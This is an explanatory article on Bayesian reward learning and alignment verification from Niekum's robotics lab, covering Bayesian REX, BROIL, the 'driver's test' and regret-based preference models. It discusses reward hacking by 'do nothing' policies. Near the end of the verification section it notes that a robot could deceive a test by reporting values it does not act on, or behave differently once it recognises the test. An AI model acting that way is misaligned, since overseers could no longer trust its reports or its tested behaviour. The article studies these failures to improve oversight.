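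In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues object that the riskiest starting state may be the wrong place to ask, because the risk may come from a decision several steps later, where a question would be more informative. Their method chooses the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether the robot's action in each state is good enough. It has the first guarantee of this kind for noisy demonstrators, but it assumes that the demonstrator's noise level, the same parameter that caused the failure at c = 50, is known.

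The stopping rule was also flawed because adding a constant to every reward changes the optimal return, and therefore the percentage, but not which behaviour is best. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) instead divides a policy's shortfall from the optimal return by the gap between the optimal return and a random policy's return. A score of 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. On 5×5 grids, the bounds came close to 0 after five or six demonstrations.

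### Bayesian REX

All these methods solve the task again for every sampled reward. For an Atari game, each solution takes more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics processor. Brown, Coleman and colleagues removed this step with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020).

Bayesian REX learns from preferences between trajectories instead of from individual actions. Its likelihood is T-REX's Bradley-Terry probability multiplied over all the preferences, and c now sets how much to trust those preferences. The likelihood contains no optimal Q-values, so computing it doesn't require solving the task. T-REX finds one reward that makes this likelihood high, while Bayesian REX uses MCMC to sample many rewards from the posterior.

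Running every frame of every demonstration through a neural network for each new reward would still be slow. The researchers therefore train the network first and then freeze everything except its last layer. The frozen part turns each state s into 64 features, φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w^\top\phi(s)$. The predicted return of a trajectory τ becomes

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s\in\tau} w^\top \phi(s) = w^\top \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s\in\tau}\phi(s)$$

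The feature sum $\Phi_\tau$ doesn't depend on w, so the program computes it once for each demonstration and stores it. The likelihood then needs only w and the stored sums:

$$P(D, \mathcal{P} \mid w) = \prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{e^{c\,w^\top\Phi_{\tau_j}}}{e^{c\,w^\top\Phi_{\tau_i}} + e^{c\,w^\top\Phi_{\tau_j}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of preferences, and $\tau_j$ is the preferred trajectory in each pair. Testing a new reward takes only 64 multiplications per demonstration. With 66 preferences, the program drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

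The method now depends heavily on the frozen features, which may miss things that matter if they are trained only on a few rankings. The researchers therefore also trained the network to reconstruct the screen and to predict the action taken between two frames, the effect of an action, and the time between two frames.

Evaluating a policy also takes little compute. The researchers run it 100 times and average its feature sums to get $\Phi_\pi$. Its expected return under any sampled reward is then $w^\top\Phi_\pi$. They take the 0.05 quantile of these returns as the bound, which is now a lower limit on return instead of an upper limit on loss. Bounding the loss would again require solving the task for every sampled reward, to find the best possible return under each.

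The drawback is that a lower limit of, say, 31.5 doesn't show how far the policy is from optimal. Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an earlier version of the work, that the scale of the true reward is unknown, so the results are most useful for comparing policies.

### Policies that do nothing

Brown and colleagues tested whether the bound could expose reward hacking. They took four policies, A to D, from successive stages of training on the true score, and added one that does nothing. These are some of the results for Beam Rider, a shooting game:

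| Policy | Mean predicted return | 0.05-quantile bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| D (strongest) | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

Doing nothing looks like the best policy when policies are ranked by mean return. It survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps, so an average reward of 0.001 per step adds up to 102.5. But some of the sampled reward functions give about −0.016 per step, which adds up to roughly −1,557. The demonstrations contain too little evidence about such a run to show which reward functions are right. The bound accounts for this disagreement, which is lost in the mean.

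The results were worse on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break rows of bricks. The comparison for this game included a policy trained on the most probable reward in the posterior, and that policy played far better than the others.

| Policy | Mean, at first | Bound, at first | Bound, after two more rankings | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
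| D (strongest) | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 41.2 |
| Trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 | 401 |
| Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

At first, the policy that never releases the ball had a higher bound than policy A, which scores points, and the best player had the lowest bound. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings didn't show whether breaking the upper rows of bricks was good or bad. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is unfamiliar rather than harmful. The researchers fixed both errors by adding one run by the best player, ranked above all 12 demonstrations, and one run of the policy that never releases the ball, ranked below them.

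The result was worse in Seaquest, where doing nothing had a bound of 842.5 and none of the four real players had one above 25.4. One extra ranked run again fixed the problem. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the bound put doing nothing below all four players, but so did the mean. Beam Rider is therefore the only one of the five games where the bound fully corrected a mistake in the mean without extra rankings. Dropout, a way to estimate uncertainty with less compute, did worse in some games and gave doing nothing a bound of 10,478.5 in Seaquest.

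The extra rankings work well, but only after someone has thought of the bad policy and tried it. D-REX needed a similar fix for agents that sat at the start screen. The bound can also be higher for a policy trained on the learned reward than for one that scores better. In a 2,000-step test on Beam Rider, a policy trained on the learned reward had a bound of 38.1 and scored 649, while a policy trained on the true score had a bound of 19.5 and scored 2,135.

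### What "high confidence" depends on

The stated aim of Bayesian REX is to find a lower bound that the policy's return under the true reward exceeds with 95% probability, but it computes a bound that the return exceeds under 95% of the rewards sampled from the posterior. The two match only if the posterior describes well what the person might want.

The features matter most, because no amount of sampling can make up for a missing one. If a robot's features record the distance from the vase to the lamp but not whether the vase is upright, every sampled reward gives upright and toppled vases the same score, and a robot that knocks vases over can have an excellent bound. Brown and Niekum's 2019 version of Bayesian REX used features trained only on rankings, and its 95% confidence bound for doing nothing in Breakout was −134.9, below every real player. In the 2020 version, the bound at the same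 confidence level was 1.0, above the weakest player. The weight scaling and the length of the do-nothing run changed along with the features, so the features may not be the whole explanation.

The 2018 experiments were an easy test of the prior, because Brown and Niekum assumed that all weightings of the features were equally likely and then drew the true rewards for their grids from that same distribution. The 98% accuracy shows that the method works when its prior is right. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work with people, whose goals don't come from a uniform distribution.

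The model of the human is the other weak point. The failure at c = 50 came from trusting a noisy demonstrator too much, and preferences can be noisy too. The Atari bounds used rankings based on the true score, which avoids the mistakes that T-REX's crowd workers made. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only safe with respect to the assumptions that we make", which include good features, accurate preferences and a sampler that explores the posterior quickly. They leave to future work the problem of detecting when a relevant feature is missing.

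### Training for the bad cases

A bound can also guide the choice of policy. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL), look for a policy that does well on average across the posterior without doing terribly under the least favourable rewards. VaR is a poor target for this. Optimizing it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. BROIL uses conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), which is the average over those worst outcomes:

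$$\max_\pi \; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

Here ψ measures performance under a reward R, either as the policy's return or as its margin over the demonstrator. With q = 0.95, CVaR is the average performance in the worst 5% of cases. The user chooses λ, which runs from 0 (only the worst cases count) to 1 (only the average counts). When the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known, the optimization problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Solving it for a grid of 3,600 squares took about two minutes on a laptop, once the reward samples were available.

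In one experiment, a factory machine ages through four states, and in each the policy can replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small risk of a very high cost, which grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts. With λ = 0 and q = 0.99, it always replaces them in the last state and sometimes does so in the two states before. Policies in between have slightly lower expected returns but much better results in the worst cases. The experiment uses a prior over costs and no demonstrations, so it tests only the optimization.

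BROIL's inventors say that it doesn't guarantee safety, because it protects only against rewards that the posterior includes. The linear program is also unsuitable for most robots, which have continuous movements and uncertain dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to tasks with these properties by improving the policy in small steps towards the same objective.

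## From robot learning to AI alignment: later work and careers

The bounds in the 2018 paper and in Bayesian REX start from a policy that someone can run or analyse, but a person who receives a finished robot may only be able to ask it questions. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues, including Niekum, looked for the shortest set of questions that would show whether such a robot acts well by that person's standards. They called it a "driver's test" because one test should work for any robot. The paper explicitly extended the lab's work to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

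The paper defines alignment through the person's reward function, R. A policy π′ is ε-value aligned in an environment if

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The left side is the policy loss from the 2018 bound, computed separately for each state instead of averaged over starting states. A car that drives well from everywhere except one junction can therefore still fail. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

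### Why fitting the person's behaviour is not enough

Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function R′. The tester can then ask about R′ instead of watching the robot in every state. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal. For the same reason, it would pass a test that only checks whether the person's own policy is optimal under R′.

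The paper illustrates the problem with a grid of white and grey squares, which have rewards w₀ and w₁. In a simplified version, a robot at a junction can reach the exit through one grey square or by a detour of three white ones. The person's rewards are −1 for white and −5 for grey, so the person takes the detour. If the robot's rewards are instead 0 for white and −1 for grey, the detour is still optimal, so these rewards fit everything the person does. But wandering around the white squares forever is also optimal, because they carry no penalty, so the robot may never reach the exit.

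The solution is to require that the robot's reward rank the person's choices strictly above those the person would reject. Ignoring the discount, lingering on white must receive a negative reward (w₀ < 0), and the detour must receive a higher reward than the shortcut (3w₀ > w₁). A robot with weights of −1 and −10 passes, although its weights differ from the person's. A robot with −1 and −2 fails because it would take the shortcut. The weights 0 and −1 now fail as well.

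The set of weights that meet all such conditions is the aligned reward polytope. In general, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

$$w'^\top\left(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\right) > 0$$

for every state s, every action a that is optimal for the person, and every action b that is not. $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ contains the expected feature counts from taking action a in state s and then following the person's optimal policy. A program can compute these inequalities once, drop the redundant ones and reuse the rest for every robot. Any rational robot that satisfies them is exactly aligned in that environment, and the tester never has to work out its policy.

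### Which questions suffice

If the robot is rational and its reward is a weighted sum of the same k features as the person's, four kinds of question are enough:

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The reward weights | 1 |
| The reward in chosen states | At most k |
| The values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the most states that can follow one action |
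| Preferences between trajectories | A number that grows logarithmically with the precision required |

Rewards in k suitable states give k linear equations, which the tester solves for the weights. Values also give linear equations, because the reward in a state is the value of an action there minus the discounted value of what follows. Each preference rules out the weights on one side of a plane, as in the D-REX analysis.

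Asking a robot only for its actions can't give certainty, because a robot that acts at random might choose correctly every time it is tested. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing which states to ask about. One picks critical states, where the best action is much better than the average action. Another, SCOT, uses trajectories that would teach the reward efficiently. The last picks the states that produce the non-redundant inequalities.

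In one small grid, the robot has to cross an island without entering the water. The goal is worth 50, each land square −1 and each water square −50. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot. They check that it prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and crossing land to crossing water.

The researchers also generated random grids and 50 random reward functions for each. Asking for weights or preferences caught every misaligned robot. SCOT was nearly perfect but needed more questions than the inequality rule. The inequality rule passed more misaligned robots than SCOT did. The critical-state rule needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward was no more complicated.

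The driving experiment was harder because the tester no longer had a written reward function. A simulated person answered preference questions about pairs of car trajectories, and a program condensed the answers into a test. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers added little accuracy.

That accuracy shows only how well a short test predicts the result of a long one, not how safely the car drives. The researchers counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the true one on a much longer list of preference questions, drawn from the same process. In a pilot study with real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had tried to balance the aligned and misaligned cases, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They labeled each case by judging whether a single trajectory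 seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because a reward function can look fine on one trajectory and fail in states that the trajectory never reaches.

### Two environments built for testing

A robot that passes a test in one environment may fail in another. Brown and colleagues proved that a tester who can build any environment needs only two of them to check a robot across all environments with the same states and rewards.

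Rewards are rescaled so that the person's worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In both test environments, the robot can either stay where it is forever or gamble. If it wins, it moves permanently to the best state, and if it loses, to the worst. Suppose the person values some state at 0.60. In one environment the chance of winning from that state is 55%, so the person would stay. In the other it is 65%, so the person would gamble. A robot that makes the same two choices must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65.

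The tester sets the odds separately for each state, so the tester can recover the robot's whole reward function from the two policies to within a chosen margin. A margin of ε(1 − γ)/2 guarantees ε-value alignment. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and limiting the loss to 1 requires a margin of 0.005.

"Two queries" understates the size of the test, because each query requires an action for every state. The proof also leaves out robots that value all states equally, which could pass by luck. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because nobody can build a kitchen where a robot can gamble on moving permanently to the best or worst possible state.

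### What the test takes for granted

The exact guarantees rely on the robot being rational, because a few answers reveal how it will behave in other situations only if it pursues the same reward function everywhere. A neural network that has learned a task imperfectly may not do so, and the guarantees don't cover it.

Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They argue that the features can be as complex as a neural network can learn, that robots can sometimes detect when their features fail to explain a person's input, and that an approximate match may still give a useful test. None of this helps if the robot's reward depends on something the tester left out. For example, the robot that moved its spoon behind people's heads could well have passed a preference test made from ordinary feeding trajectories.

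The test also needs truthful answers. The paper assumes that a rational agent can answer any question about its policy or values, and doesn't consider one that answers falsely. A robot could pass the one-question test by reporting weights that it doesn't act on. Asking for actions is safer if the tester can watch the robot take them, but those tests have no guarantee. A robot that recognised the test could also behave differently afterwards.

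### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

T-REX, Bayesian REX and the driving test all learn from preferences, so they depend on how people choose between two trajectories. The usual Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people compare the total reward of each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, again including Niekum, argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that this assumption is often wrong.

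Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step it takes before reaching a goal, and a person compares two clips of two steps each. In one the robot walks towards the goal, and in the other it walks away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most people would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues also describe a car speeding towards a wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The formula predicts that people will prefer the first car, which has the higher reward so far because it hasn't hit anything yet.

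They propose that people judge by regret, which is how much expected return the decisions in a clip σ throw away:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}(\sigma_2)}}$$

Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0. Each step away has a regret of 2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to come back. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the formula gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Regret also measures how good a decision was regardless of luck, so buying a lottery ticket can count as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

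The two models agree when the task has no randomness and both clips start in the same state and run to the end. They differ most for short clips from the middle of a task. T-REX's crowd workers ranked whole recordings, so this criticism applies more strongly to Christiano's short clips.

Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are always enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies, while preferences based on summed reward sometimes aren't. For example, if an agent gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward changes this to +1, and the best policy becomes avoiding the goal and continuing to walk. Preferences between clips of equal length stay the same because the difference in their total reward doesn't change.

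To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10×10 grid, earning $50 at its destination and losing $50 if it hits a sheep. Roads cost money, and the grid also had coins and roadblocks. After playing, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

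| Model of preferences | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Its loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model's loss of 0.62. The difference mattered more for learning. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often, while with about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected extra preferences specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without them it did worse than a random policy.

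This is good evidence from one game whose rules and rewards the workers had just been taught. It is less clear that people can recognise good decisions in a task they don't understand. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that summed reward remains attractive because it makes learning a reward function simpler. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training AI systems on people's judgements, and developers use it for language models.)

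Computing regret requires optimal values, which brings back the heavy computation that T-REX had avoided. In *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by replacing regret with the log-probabilities of the policy's own actions. Supervised learning can then train the policy directly, without a reward function or reinforcement learning. On simulated robot tasks with image inputs, their method ran 1.6 times as fast as one that learns a reward first, and with dense comparisons it matched or beat that method's success rate in most tasks. However, the preferences in those tests came from a regret formula, and results with real human preferences were mixed.

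### The students

Seven doctoral students whom Niekum supervised or co-supervised at Austin had finished by the end of 2022. Niekum lists their dissertations:

| Student | Finished | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Brown | 2020 | *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* |
| Ajinkya Jain | 2021 | *Learning and Leveraging Kinematics for Robot Motion Planning Under Uncertainty* |
| Yuchen Cui | 2021 | *Efficient Algorithms for Low-Effort Human Teaching of Robots* |
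| Akanksha Saran | 2021 | *Leveraging Multimodal Human Cues to Enhance Robot Learning from Demonstration* |
| Prasoon Goyal | 2022 | *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems* |
| Wonjoon Goo | 2022 | *Imitation Learning with Auxiliary, Suboptimal, and Task-Agnostic Data* |
| Mincheol Kim | 2022 | *Reliable, Robust, and Adaptable Dexterous Manipulation via Mechanical and Computational Optimization* |

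Jain and Kim, both mechanical engineers, worked on how robots move and handle objects. The other five studied how people can tell a machine what to do through demonstrations, rankings, gaze or language.

Brown has moved furthest into alignment. After two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, Brown became an assistant professor at the University of Utah in 2022 and has taught a course there called Human-AI Alignment. Brown's funding has included $140,000 from Open Philanthropy for "Value Alignment of AI Systems" and an NSF grant of $439,425 for guarantees on learned rewards and policies. In slides that share the NSF grant's title, *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (2025), Brown presents the work as part of the alignment problem. *ConeCut* (2025), listed on Brown's *Publications* page, is about removing redundant preferences and appeared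 at a workshop on language models. The driver's test needed a similar step to keep its list of questions short. Alignment is only part of Brown's research, which also includes surgical robots, robot swarms and a powered neck brace.

Cui stayed closer to PeARL's original subject and is now an assistant professor of computer science at UCLA. She leads the UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab, whose goal is to build robots that help people in everyday places. One of the lab's three themes is the quality of demonstration data. *How to Train Your Robots?*, a 2025 paper listed in Cui's bibliography, studies how the way people give demonstrations affects imitation learning.

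Three other students were still working on their doctorates when the lab closed in 2022: Caleb Chuck, who had started in 2017, and Harshit Sikchi and Christina Yuan, who had started in 2020. Sikchi was one of the three lead authors of *Contrastive Preference Learning* and also worked on rank-game, a method that learns from both preferences and demonstrations. Sikchi has since finished the doctorate, with Niekum and Amy Zhang as co-advisors, and is a researcher at OpenAI.

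Josiah Hanna, whom PeARL listed as an affiliate, led much of the off-policy evaluation work. Peter Stone supervised Hanna's doctorate, and Niekum sat on the dissertation committee.

### SCALAR and Niekum's case for starting early

Niekum's description of the research has changed since the move to Massachusetts. On an earlier UMass Amherst page, the new lab, SCALAR, had a goal much like PeARL's, which was to get robots and other learning agents into the real world "with minimal expert intervention". The current page puts alignment with human objectives and safe deployment first, and describes work ranging from large language models to robotics. Niekum is now a full professor at UMass Amherst and an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Robotics.

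The change of emphasis had begun before the move. From 2018 to early 2021, Niekum's usual talk was "Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics". By June 2022 it was "The Role of Guarantees in Value Alignment". In February 2023, Niekum presented the regret model at an alignment workshop at OpenAI. Brown spoke about causal confusion in reward learning at an OpenAI alignment workshop the same month.

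In his profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Niekum argues that developers probably can't fix every alignment problem, safety problem or social harm after building a system. He thinks they can deal with many of these better at the design stage, for example by using learning methods that take risk into account or by building models that outsiders can audit. He says this research has to start now, because by the time many harms appear it will be too late to change the underlying technology or the habits that have formed around it.

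The driver's test supports part of this argument. It examines a finished robot, but its guarantees depend on the robot sharing features with the tester and on honest access to the robot's values or preferences. Both are much easier to provide during design than to add afterwards.
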